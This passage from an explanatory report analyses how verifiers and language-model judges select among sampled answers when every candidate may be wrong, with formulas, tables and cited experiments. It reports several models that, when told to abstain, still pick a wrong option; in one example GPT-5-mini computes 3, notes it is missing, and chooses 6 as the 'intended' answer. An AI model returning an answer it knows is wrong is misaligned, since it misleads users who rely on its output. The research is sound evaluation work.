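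A fixed cut-off is harder to defend. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2, a later dataset with different responses and raters. Differences between prompts also accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores on HelpSteer2, but for almost none of the variation in the human ratings. Uniformly low scores may therefore reflect something about the question, such as its length, rather than bad answers.

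Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small models to match both the average human rating for each prompt and the differences in rating between its responses. At 1.7 billion parameters, this raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points compared with training on the differences alone, but slightly lowered accuracy in ranking responses to the same prompt, from 76.1% to 75.3%. A developer who tested only rankings would therefore have picked the model trained on differences alone, even though it was worse at judging how good responses were overall.

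### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers have discussed the same problem since at least 1989, when Bas van Fraassen raised it against *inference to the best explanation*, the practice of accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its available rivals. He objected that we can only compare the hypotheses that somebody has thought of. If the true one isn't among them, the winner is the best of a bad lot, however well we judge explanations.

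The argument has the same structure as Iyengar's product for best-of-N, except that the chance that the truth is among the hypotheses considered replaces coverage. Believing the top-ranked hypothesis therefore requires an extra premise about where the hypotheses came from, which comparing them with one another cannot supply.

Peter Lipton, a defender of inference to the best explanation, replied that we can always compare a hypothesis with its own negation. If "a burglar broke in" beats "no burglar broke in", we have judged the first hypothesis absolutely, without needing a list of other explanations. Dellsén answers in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* that any hypothesis that offers some explanation, however far-fetched, would win this comparison. Suppose someone comes home to a broken lock and missing valuables. "A burglar broke in" explains these facts, while "no burglar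 broke in" explains nothing, so the burglary hypothesis wins automatically.

Dellsén's point also applies to selectors. Adding "none of these is correct" to the candidates achieves little if the verifier scores it like an ordinary answer, because it contains no working to assess. Its score has to be defined separately, which is why Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject every answer and train the reward model on those rejections.

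Dellsén recommends changing the rule of inference instead of dismissing the objection. One option is to accept the best explanation only if it is good enough, which corresponds to a threshold on an absolute score. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, proposes requiring justified beliefs about the full set of easily available explanations before applying the rule. Engineers have an advantage over scientists choosing between theories because they can measure how often a model's candidates include the truth on questions with known answers. But this measurement is an average over questions, so it cannot establish whether the candidates for a particular new question include the truth.

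### When a least-wrong answer is worth having

The bad-lot argument concerns whether to believe the top-ranked candidate. An answer can be useful without being entirely correct, so the best of a bad lot may still be what the user needs. Returning the best candidate makes sense whenever its expected value to the user is higher than that of returning nothing.

Whether the least-wrong answer is useful depends on the task, as two chess tasks from Guan and Du show. In one, the model must complete a move by naming a legal destination square, and all illegal moves are equally useless. In the other, the model suggests White's fourteenth move in a grandmaster game, and a chess engine scores the resulting position in units of a pawn. Even if none of eight suggestions is the best possible move, some are still better than others, and a player who has to move would rather have the strongest one than no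 suggestion.

Partial credit works the same way. An examiner might give most of the marks for two of the three solutions of x³ = x. In the train example, a passenger would hardly mind being told 216 minutes, but the verifier scored 275 higher. A least-wrong answer is valuable only if the scores measure the kind of closeness the user cares about.

The same reasoning applies to a draft that somebody will edit. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to write a function from scratch. Repairing a nearly correct draft takes 20 minutes, which saves 40. A draft based on the wrong approach wastes 30 minutes before the programmer gives up and starts again. Drafts then save time on average if more than about 43% of them are repairable, even if none are correct.

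This calculation assumes that the programmer checks the draft. If the draft is presented as a finished answer with the verifier's approval, the programmer may use it unchanged, and the fault that would have taken 20 minutes to repair ends up in the running program. Rho and Lee note that minor errors can be acceptable in a response to a creative request but not in an answer to a factual question, which requires precision.

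## What language models do when no listed option is correct

A language model that reads a whole list of answers can solve the question itself and reject the list if its answer is missing, instead of only ranking the options. Researchers test this by deleting the correct option from multiple-choice questions and recording what the model does. Even a model that always picks the correct option when it is listed sometimes picks a wrong one after that option is deleted. How often this happens depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

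### Two early experiments

In February 2024, Wang, Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea that models select the "least incorrect" option, in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (MCQA means multiple-choice question answering). To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every ordering of the options. They then replaced the correct option with "None of the above". On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Llama 3 70B chose the new option 23% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 60% of the time.

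In a second test, which supports the hypothesis more directly, Wang and colleagues showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. Llama 3 70B rejected only 42% of the wrong options and GPT-4o 73%, although the models had answered these questions correctly in every ordering of the options. A model can therefore pick the right answer from a list and still accept some of the wrong options when it sees them alone.

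In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models questions with two wrong options and no "none of the above". For example, they asked for 59 + 63, listed 117 and 123, and told the model to reply only with A or B. A model passed if it gave the right answer anyway or pointed out that neither option was correct. GPT-4o never passed and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never did, though both scored 100% when one of the two options was right. Warning the models that the answer might not be listed raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 99%, but GPT-4o's only to 0.9%.

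### Mathematics questions with a reward for abstaining

Those models are now several generations old. Kim and Jung (2026) tested newer ones in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* and made abstention an explicit choice. They started with 1,237 ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Deleting the official answer sometimes leaves another correct option. For example, one question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and "15:60" is still correct after the official answer, "1:04", is deleted. Kim and Jung dropped 72 questions with a possible second answer and 47 with faulty labels, which left 1,118.

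The model received the nine remaining options, wrote out its reasoning, and replied with a letter or ABSTAIN. The prompt set the score at 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It also included the instruction "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN." Since no option was correct, abstaining always scored best. Each model answered every question three times in this form and three times with all ten options. The last column of the table covers only the questions that the model answered correctly in all three of its ten-option attempts.

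| Model | Correct with the answer on the list | Wrong option after removal, all questions | Wrong option after removal, reliably solved questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 16.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
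| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 18.9% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

A model's accuracy on the original questions is a poor predictor of how often it will reject every option when none is correct. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored within half a point of each other on the original questions, but Sonnet chose a wrong option twice as often as Gemini once the correct one was removed. The small Qwen3-8B seems to do best on the reliably solved questions, but the rates exclude the roughly 23% of its replies that were incomplete or had no readable answer.

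Ignorance can't explain much of the last column, because the models had solved those questions in all three attempts. But all-wrong sets come mostly from questions that a model does not reliably solve. The table implies that GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on about half of the 50 questions it did not reliably solve, compared with 12.8% of those it did. GPT-4.1-nano chose a wrong option on about 65% of the 392 questions it did not reliably solve.

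All nine models are older than current ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the GPT-5 and Gemini models ran at a low reasoning setting. Newer models with more time to reason may well abstain more often.

Kim and Jung also ran a small test on 340 MMLU questions from many subjects, removing the correct option from each and leaving three wrong ones. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time, and 42.2% of the time on questions it had reliably solved. Qwen3-8B's rates were 40.3% and 32.7%. These rates are only loosely comparable with those for mathematics, since the number of options also differs, but older results show a similar pattern. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, replaced the correct option with "None of the above" for 28 models, most of them from 2024. Average accuracy fell from 74% to 35%. The fall was under 20% in college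 mathematics but around half or more in business ethics, probably because a model can calculate an answer in mathematics without using the options, but has to compare them in ethics.

### The wording of the prompt matters more than the penalty

Kim and Jung varied the penalty for a wrong answer between half a point and two points. On reliably solved questions, no model's rate of wrong choices changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. They then kept the penalty at one point and compared three instructions, the first of which told the model only to maximise its expected score. The table gives the rates of wrong choices on reliably solved questions.

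| Model | "Maximise expected score" | "If you are unsure, abstain" | "If no choice is correct, abstain" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

If a model has worked out the answer and no option matches it, every option is almost certainly wrong, so abstaining is best at all three penalties. The flat response to the penalty therefore doesn't show that models ignore it.

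The wording probably matters because exams nearly always list the right answer. A model that relies on this convention has reason to attribute a mismatch between its result and the options to its own error or to rounding, and to choose a nearby option. Telling the model that all the options may be wrong removes that reason, but an instruction that applies only "if you are unsure" does not, because the model may be confident in its calculation.

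The layout of the question also affects how often models choose a wrong option instead of "none". *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) merged the 20 options from five reading-comprehension questions about the same passage into one list and deleted two of the five correct answers. The prompt allowed "none" for any question, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still chose an option for 70% of the questions whose correct answer was missing. The rate was 24% when the same questions came one at a time, with "none of these" printed as an option. For the stronger Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rates were 17% with the merged list and 10% with separate questions.

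The drawback of the printed option is that it made most models abstain more often on answerable questions. Flash-Lite's abstention rate on these questions rose from 5% to 16%, and ten of the eleven models showed a similar rise. Kim and Jung's test couldn't measure this effect because it offered no ABSTAIN choice when the correct option was present, so a model that always abstained when it could would have had a perfect record.

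Training can make a model better at recognizing when no listed option is correct, but less accurate when one is. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with a "none of the above" option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where that option was right, and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where it was wrong.

Models almost never reject a list of wrong answers unless the prompt hints that they can. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, removed the correct answers from multiple-choice questions about videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 61% of the all-wrong lists when "None of the above" was an option, 53% when the prompt allowed it to reply "none", and 1.4% with neither. The rates for GPT-4o were 31%, 28% and 1%. Both models are old, but a system that simply asks a judge for the best candidate also gives it no hint that it can reject them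 all.

### Choosing the nearest number

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 or earlier on 300 school word problems, each with four wrong numbers and the option "Something else". When their own result wasn't listed, the models often chose the closest number. GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80% of the problems but chose "Something else" on only 17%. Llama 3 8B reasoned correctly on 77% and chose it on 19%. GPT-4o was an exception. It chose "Something else" on 98% of the problems, more than the 93% it reasoned through correctly, because a miscalculated result is usually missing from the list too.

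In a newer example from Kim and Jung, GPT-5-mini calculated the sum of an infinite series as 1.58198 and chose the option 1.581. When that option was removed, it calculated the same value, identified 1.618 as the closest option, and chose that.

In another example, GPT-5-mini correctly found that the answer was 3 and noted that 3 was not on the list. It then recalled a related problem whose answer is 6, concluded that 6 must be the intended answer, and chose it. The list also contained 2 and 4, which are closer to 3, so the model was guessing the intended answer rather than picking the closest number.

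Góral and colleagues found only a weak preference for nearby numbers. When one of the two wrong sums was closer to the truth, three models chose it 53% to 55% of the time. But these models replied with only a letter, so they had no written result to compare with the options. Some models seem to pick the option nearest to their result after doing a calculation, which leads to the answer closest to the truth only if the calculation was right.

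### Are the models only obeying the format?

In experiments without an escape option, a model that is told to reply with A or B has arguably done its job when it replies with A, even if both are wrong. Góral and colleagues replaced the wrong sums with random nouns such as "pizza" and "volcano", and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one. No noun is close to the value of 59 + 63, so these choices don't show a preference for the least wrong answer. In another test, deleting the sentence "Respond solely with A or B" raised the pass rate from 9% to 84%.

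Closer adherence to instructions may also explain why some models got worse with training. The base version of Qwen2-Math-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, passed 99% of the addition questions, while the version trained on human preferences passed 16%. A base model mostly continues the text and may not follow an instruction to reply with one letter. The pattern isn't uniform, since DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after instruction tuning and then rose to 100% after further training on human preferences.

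The objection doesn't apply to Kim and Jung's main test. ABSTAIN was a permitted reply, the instructions called for it and the scoring favoured it, so a model that chose 1.618 was disobeying the prompt. Where obedience does explain the choice, the practical problem remains, because a selector prompt that requests the best of eight candidates will produce one even if all eight are false. But the designer can fix part of that problem by changing the request.

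### Irrelevant options and plausible ones

Decision models are a new kind of model that returns a probability for each choice on a list and writes no text. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three of them in October 2026: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. Like softmax shares, their probabilities add up to 1 even when every choice is wrong. On lists with no correct choice, the top choice's average probability ranged from 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the model and the data.

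Adding "none of the above" gives that probability somewhere to go. How well this worked depended on the other choices:

| Wrong choices on the list | Jev | d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random software tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random text passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passages on topics related to the question | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Articles of the human rights convention that the court did not find violated | 37% | 7% | 17% |

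The figures show how often each model chose "none of the above". Across the whole study, Luna also refused to answer 46% of the lists of random choices, but only about 4% of most other lists, so its refusals worked as a crude form of abstention when the choices were irrelevant.

In the legal test, the model read the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights and had to pick the articles that had been breached. "None of the above" was right only if the court had found no breach, as it had in 153 of the 1,000 test cases. These figures are hard to interpret, since a model could fail because it predicts courts badly rather than because it is reluctant to reject a list. Still, a capable model's wrong candidates are usually plausible attempts at the question, so they resemble the related passages and the legal articles more than the random lists.

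### Human test-takers

People make the same mistake. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 0.61 to 0.42 when "none of the above" was the right answer. They also cite research on police line-ups, where witnesses tend to pick somebody even when they should pick nobody.

Góral and colleagues gave 50 people a quiz of 30 additions, three of which had no correct option. The participants could type any reply. They averaged 26.5 out of 27 on the ordinary questions and about 2 out of 3 on the trick ones, and 14 people missed all three. (The published counts for the trick questions don't quite add up, so these figures are approximate.)

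Models may learn to choose among wrong answers from the human preferences they are trained on. Góral and colleagues looked at 50 mathematical examples from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset that Anthropic released for training models. In more than 40% of them, the preferred answer was wrong. In one example, the problem was to solve 23z + 3 = 10 for z, which gives about 0.30. The annotator preferred 0.7 to 2.6, the less wrong of two wrong answers, and a model trained on that choice learns the same preference. It is still a guess that such examples cause the behaviour in these experiments.

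### From listed options to free-form candidates

Multiple choice is a reasonable stand-in for a judge that compares several candidates side by side and picks the best, though the percentages don't transfer directly. It provides little evidence about a reward model that scores each candidate without seeing the others.

Rejecting every option is harder in practice than on a test, because a model's own samples can reflect its misconceptions, as some did in Bank-World, whereas a test's wrong options are invented by exam writers. A judge built on the same model may have the same misconception, and then it has no correct answer of its own to compare with the candidates.

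A free-form candidate may be easier to reject than a listed option because it usually comes with its working, which the judge can check. Checking helped in the video tests, where telling the small model Qwen3-VL to compare each option with the video before answering raised its detection of all-wrong lists from 17% to 48%. In Kim and Jung's test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a wrong option on 13.6% of reliably solved questions when it wrote out its reasoning, and on 69.5% when it answered directly. GPT-5-mini's rates were nearly the same, at 12.8% with written reasoning and 13.4% without.

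The 2024 single-option test most closely resembles a verifier that accepts or rejects candidates one by one. Models saw one option and were asked whether it was correct. GPT-4o accepted 27% of the wrong options, even without the pressure to choose from a list.

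## How verifier errors let wrong answers through

A verifier that judges candidates one at a time can reject a set of wrong answers, but only by rejecting every candidate in it. If it mistakenly accepts even one, a wrong answer gets through, and each extra sample is another chance for that mistake.

Such a verifier has a *true positive rate*, τ (called t earlier), the share of correct candidates it accepts, and a *false positive rate*, f, the share of wrong candidates it accepts. GPT-4o accepted 27% of the wrong options when it saw them alone, so its f on that test was 0.27. In this report, a false positive is always a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the term for a solution that reaches the right final answer through faulty reasoning.

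### The chance that a verifier accepts something

Suppose all N candidates are wrong and the verifier's mistakes on them are independent. It rejects all of them with probability (1 − f)^N, so

P(it accepts at least one) = 1 − (1 − f)^N

| False positive rate, f | 1 candidate | 8 candidates | 32 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 0.27 | 27% | 92% | practically 100% |

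When all 32 candidate answers are wrong, a verifier that catches 19 out of 20 wrong answers still approves at least one of them about four times out of five.

The table assumes that f is the same on every question, which is rarely true. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written by language models against the public tests of CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. On most problems the tests let no wrong programs through, but on some they let many through. If f is 0.5 on one question in ten and zero on the rest, the average is still 0.05. But with 32 candidates, the verifier now approves a wrong answer in only about 10% of all-wrong sets, because it almost always approves one on the questions with weak tests and never does on the rest.

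If all 32 candidates give the same wrong answer and the verifier gives every copy the same verdict, the chance that it accepts the answer is still f, the same as for a single copy.

### The precision ceiling

Most real questions fall between hopeless and easy, so an accepted answer might be right. Iyengar's formula gives the probability that it is right when the selector picks at random among the accepted candidates.

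As before, p is the solve rate, a = τp is the chance that one sample is both correct and accepted, and s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted at all. Picking at random among the accepted candidates is the same as shuffling all the candidates and taking the first accepted one. For the k-th candidate in the shuffled order to be a correct answer that the system returns, the verifier must reject the k − 1 before it and accept this one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding this up over all N positions gives

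S = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N−1) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The same formula also applies to a system that draws one sample at a time and stops at the first acceptance. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of success approaches a/s and never exceeds it. This limit, called the *precision ceiling*, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

Suppose a hard question has p = 0.01 and the verifier has τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05. Out of 1,000 samples, ten are correct, and the verifier accepts nine of them. It also accepts about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 15% of the time.

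| Samples, N | Set contains a correct answer | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 8 | 8% | 6% | 32% | 62% |
| 32 | 28% | 13% | 72% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | 15% | 84% | under 1% |

Increasing the number of samples from 32 to 100 more than doubles coverage but raises the chance of a correct answer by only two percentage points. The extra samples mostly turn abstentions into wrong answers.

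Dividing the top and bottom of a/s by τp shows which property of the verifier matters:

a / s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p) × (f / τ))

The ceiling depends on the verifier only through the ratio f/τ. In the example, a verifier that accepted every correct answer would raise the ceiling only from 15% to 17%. Cutting f from 0.05 to 0.005 would raise it to 65%, and a ceiling of 90% would need an f of about 0.001. The original verifier would be good enough on a question the model solves half the time, where the ceiling is 95%, so verification has to be most accurate on questions the model rarely solves.

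A stricter threshold lowers f but usually lowers τ as well. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, a language model estimated the probability that a patch was correct. With one attempt per issue, submitting every patch resolved 32.5% of the issues, while submitting only patches that scored above 0.5 resolved 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses this trade-off in general and shows that coverage and the verifier's two error rates together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

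### What random errors did to one verifier

We can check these formulas against the GSM8K experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, because the verifier's error rates there are known exactly. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random gives τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and it lowered success from 77.2% (the full coverage) to 53.1%. Flipping half of them makes both rates 0.5, so f/τ is 1, the ceiling is p, and the verifier adds nothing. Measured success in that case was 21.1%, compared with 20.9% for a single sample.

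The perfect verifier rejected every candidate on the 117 or so questions whose 32 answers were all wrong. With 10% of the verdicts flipped, the chance of at least one acceptance on any one question is 1 − 0.9^32, or 97%, so on average the verifier would approve a wrong answer on about 113 of these questions. This does not change the success rate, because these questions count as failures either way.

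A verifier can also accurately check something other than correctness. One version checked only whether the answer had the required format and succeeded on 21.3% of the questions, no better than chance. A majority vote with no verifier reached 45.5%.

Random errors did far less harm when the same verifier supplied the reward for training the model than when it selected answers. Flipping 10% of the verdicts eliminated 43% of the possible gain from selection but had no measurable effect on training. Training averages the verdicts over many samples, so random errors largely cancel, but in selection a single false positive can determine which candidate is returned.

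### Unit tests and the cost of trying again

In the first detailed study of this ceiling, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short Python programs for the HumanEval benchmark and accepted any program that passed the benchmark's original tests. They then ran the accepted programs on HumanEval+, which adds many hidden tests, and counted a program as correct only if it passed those too.

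Resampling until a program passes cannot raise accuracy above the share of passing programs that are correct. If a stronger model's first attempt is correct more often than that, a weaker model cannot match it with any number of attempts. This was true of several of the tested models compared with GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong programs. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. Although the attempts themselves carried no penalty, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, and it was sometimes zero when the penalty for wrong programs was high.

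Further attempts can hurt even when the compute they use is ignored. On a single question with fixed rates, the best limit on attempts is either zero or infinity, because each further attempt has the same expected gain or loss if the system reaches it. A limit in between can be best when the system faces a mix of easy and hard questions.

Suppose half the questions have a solve rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.01, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (τ = 0.9) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). Of the answers accepted on the first attempt, 86% are correct, because most come from easy questions. By the tenth attempt, the system has already accepted an answer to nearly all the easy questions, and only 19% of the answers accepted on that attempt are correct. If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, stopping after five attempts gives the highest expected score.

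When a verifier rejects nine answers and accepts the tenth, the rejections are a reason to distrust the tenth, even though the verifier treats it like any other answer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a related result for mathematical solutions that first pass after N attempts. Its measurements show that the share of false positives rises with the number of attempts needed, and that language-model judges underestimate this share.

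### Better models make more convincing mistakes

Iyengar found that the false positive rate f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, rises as models improve. Across 17 models on HumanEval with its original tests, f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking the models by f gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives, which is compatible with Iyengar's result because the two use different denominators. Iyengar divides the wrong programs that pass by all wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues divide them by all programs that pass. Suppose a strong model solves 90% of tasks and 31% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak model solves 10% of tasks and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. If every correct program passes, about 3% of the strong model's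 passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

When every candidate is wrong, Iyengar's rate applies because it is calculated over wrong answers only. If each of eight wrong programs had the same chance f of passing, the chance that at least one passes would be 11% at Vicuna's rate and 95% at GPT-4o's. The true gap is probably smaller because the false positives are concentrated in tasks with poor tests.

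Language-model judges show the same pattern. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o mini check Qwen2.5 models' answers to GSM8K problems without showing it the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. Above 7 billion parameters, the differences were within the margin of error.

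A stronger judge accepted fewer wrong answers. On harder mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all the answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. All these models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current judges. The comparison between a fixed judge and a changing generator should apply better to newer models.

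Verifiers that output a score can let wrong answers through partly because their threshold was set for a different generator. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19 reward models. When he reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, that number fell to 9. The reward models had been giving higher scores to the larger model's correct answers as well as its wrong ones. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so replacing the generator may mean writing better tests.

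An operator won't see this problem in the verifier's own statistics. Rajput and colleagues ran a system that delivered a small model's answer if the verifier accepted it and a stronger model's answer otherwise. They also repeatedly retrained the small model on the stronger model's corrections. The error rate of the delivered answers stayed at about 3% when measured with the verifier, but when measured against the answer key it started at 14% and reached 32%, because the retraining damaged the small model. Measuring f therefore requires a way to check answers that is independent of the verifier.

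### Why the highest score goes to the most convincing error

A top-score selector has no acceptance step, so its success depends on the highest scores rather than on average accuracy. Let Y be the score of a randomly chosen correct candidate, and H(y) the probability that any one candidate scores below y. Iyengar shows that top-score selection succeeds with probability

S = N × p × E[H(Y)^(N−1)]

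Selection succeeds when the highest-scoring of the N candidates is correct. As N grows, only scores near the top of the range win, so the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among candidates with those scores. A verifier can separate right from wrong answers well on average and still fail to do so among the highest-scoring candidates.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) model the choice as a comparison between the best correct score and the best wrong score. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The mean matters most when n is small. When n is large, the group with the wider spread has the higher best score, even if its mean is lower.

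Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A random correct answer then outscores a random wrong one 80% of the time. The estimates below ignore that the two groups usually differ in size.

| Answers in each group | Best correct score | Best wrong score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
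| 90 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

Setting the two estimates equal gives the turning point:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. Here that is e^4.5, or about 90. Beyond this point, more samples tend to make the selector worse.

Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in real scores. They had six reward models score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy rose with N and then fell. They propose a rule that estimates the turning point from the scores alone and stops sampling there, which improved accuracy where the decline occurred. However, the rule fits two groups to the scores and treats the group with the higher average as correct. If every answer were wrong, it would still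 treat the higher-scoring group as correct.

When every candidate is wrong, the contest is among the wrong answers only, and the widest misjudgement has a large advantage. Suppose each score is the sum of the candidate's real merit and an independent error by the verifier, both normally distributed. On average, merit then accounts for this share of the winner's lead over a typical candidate:

(variance of merit) / (variance of merit + variance of error)

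If the errors have twice the standard deviation of merit, the winner is still somewhat better than average, but merit accounts for only one fifth of its lead and verifier error for the rest. Drawing more samples raises the winning score, but four fifths of that rise is also error, so a threshold that works for one sample is too low for the best of many. The fifth that reflects merit brings the winner closer to the truth only if the verifier rewards closeness. A verifier that rewards something else, such as tidy working, could score 275 above 216 in the train example.

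A verifier may select a wrong answer because of its position in the list, even if the answer is not convincing. In the video experiments of *Selecting or Solving?*, the weak verifier Phi-3.5-Vision tended to favour options near the start of the list. On one benchmark, it picked option A more often than A was correct, by 8 percentage points. The stronger verifiers did not show this bias.

How often the top-scoring candidate is right also depends on the subject. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the top-scoring candidate was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for candidates selected by language-model judges. On GPQA's science questions, the top-scoring candidate was right only about 43% of the time, worse than a single call to a judge.

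### Why asking more judges may not help

Taking a majority vote among several judges works well for catching wrong answers when the judges' mistakes are independent. If three independent judges each accept 10% of wrong answers, a majority vote would accept only 2.8%.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, though. On average, a judge accepted 51% of Iyengar's 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, which came from Llama 3.1 70B. If the eight judges had erred independently at that rate, six or more would have accepted the same wrong answer about 15% of the time. This actually happened for a third of the answers.

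Whether extra calls help follows from the ratio f/τ. Let F_k be the share of wrong answers that a majority of k calls accepts, and T_k the share of correct answers. Compared with a single call, k calls lower the precision ceiling exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

In other words, the vote does harm if it increases acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of correct ones.

In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are convincing, and a judge accepts each of them 75% of the time. It accepts each of the others only 5% of the time, so one call accepts 47% of wrong answers overall. Each extra call makes the majority vote more predictable, so a large panel accepts nearly all the convincing wrong answers and almost none of the others, or about 60% of wrong answers in total. If the judges all accept the same 90% of correct answers, τ, the share of correct answers accepted,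 stays at 90% however many calls are made. With a solve rate of 0.4, the precision ceiling therefore falls from 56% with one call to 50% with a large panel.

Extra calls can still help when f rises, as long as τ rises more. If a judge accepts each correct answer 60% of the time, one call accepts 60% of them and a large panel accepts nearly all. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel accepts the same additional wrong answers as before.

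The real judges came close to the first case on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. Each call went to one of the eight judges, chosen at random.

| Change from one call to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling | 72% to 72% | 57% to 64% |
| Success rate | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

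Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, but the average barely changed. On GPQA, nine calls raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions, and the gain was largest with 64 samples.

Error rates measured over a whole benchmark can also mislead, because judges are not equally accurate on easy and hard questions. Iyengar used average rates to predict the benefit of nine calls on GPQA with 64 samples and got 10 percentage points, but the actual benefit was 4.8. An operator who cares about all-wrong sets should therefore measure f on questions the model fails, because it may differ there from the average over all wrong answers.

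### What a better verifier changes

When a model cannot solve a question and all 32 candidates are wrong, reducing f from 0.05 to 0.001 lowers the chance that the verifier approves at least one of them from 81% to about 3%. The chance of returning a correct answer remains zero. The better verifier turns most of the wrong answers into abstentions, which helps anyone who would have acted on those answers.

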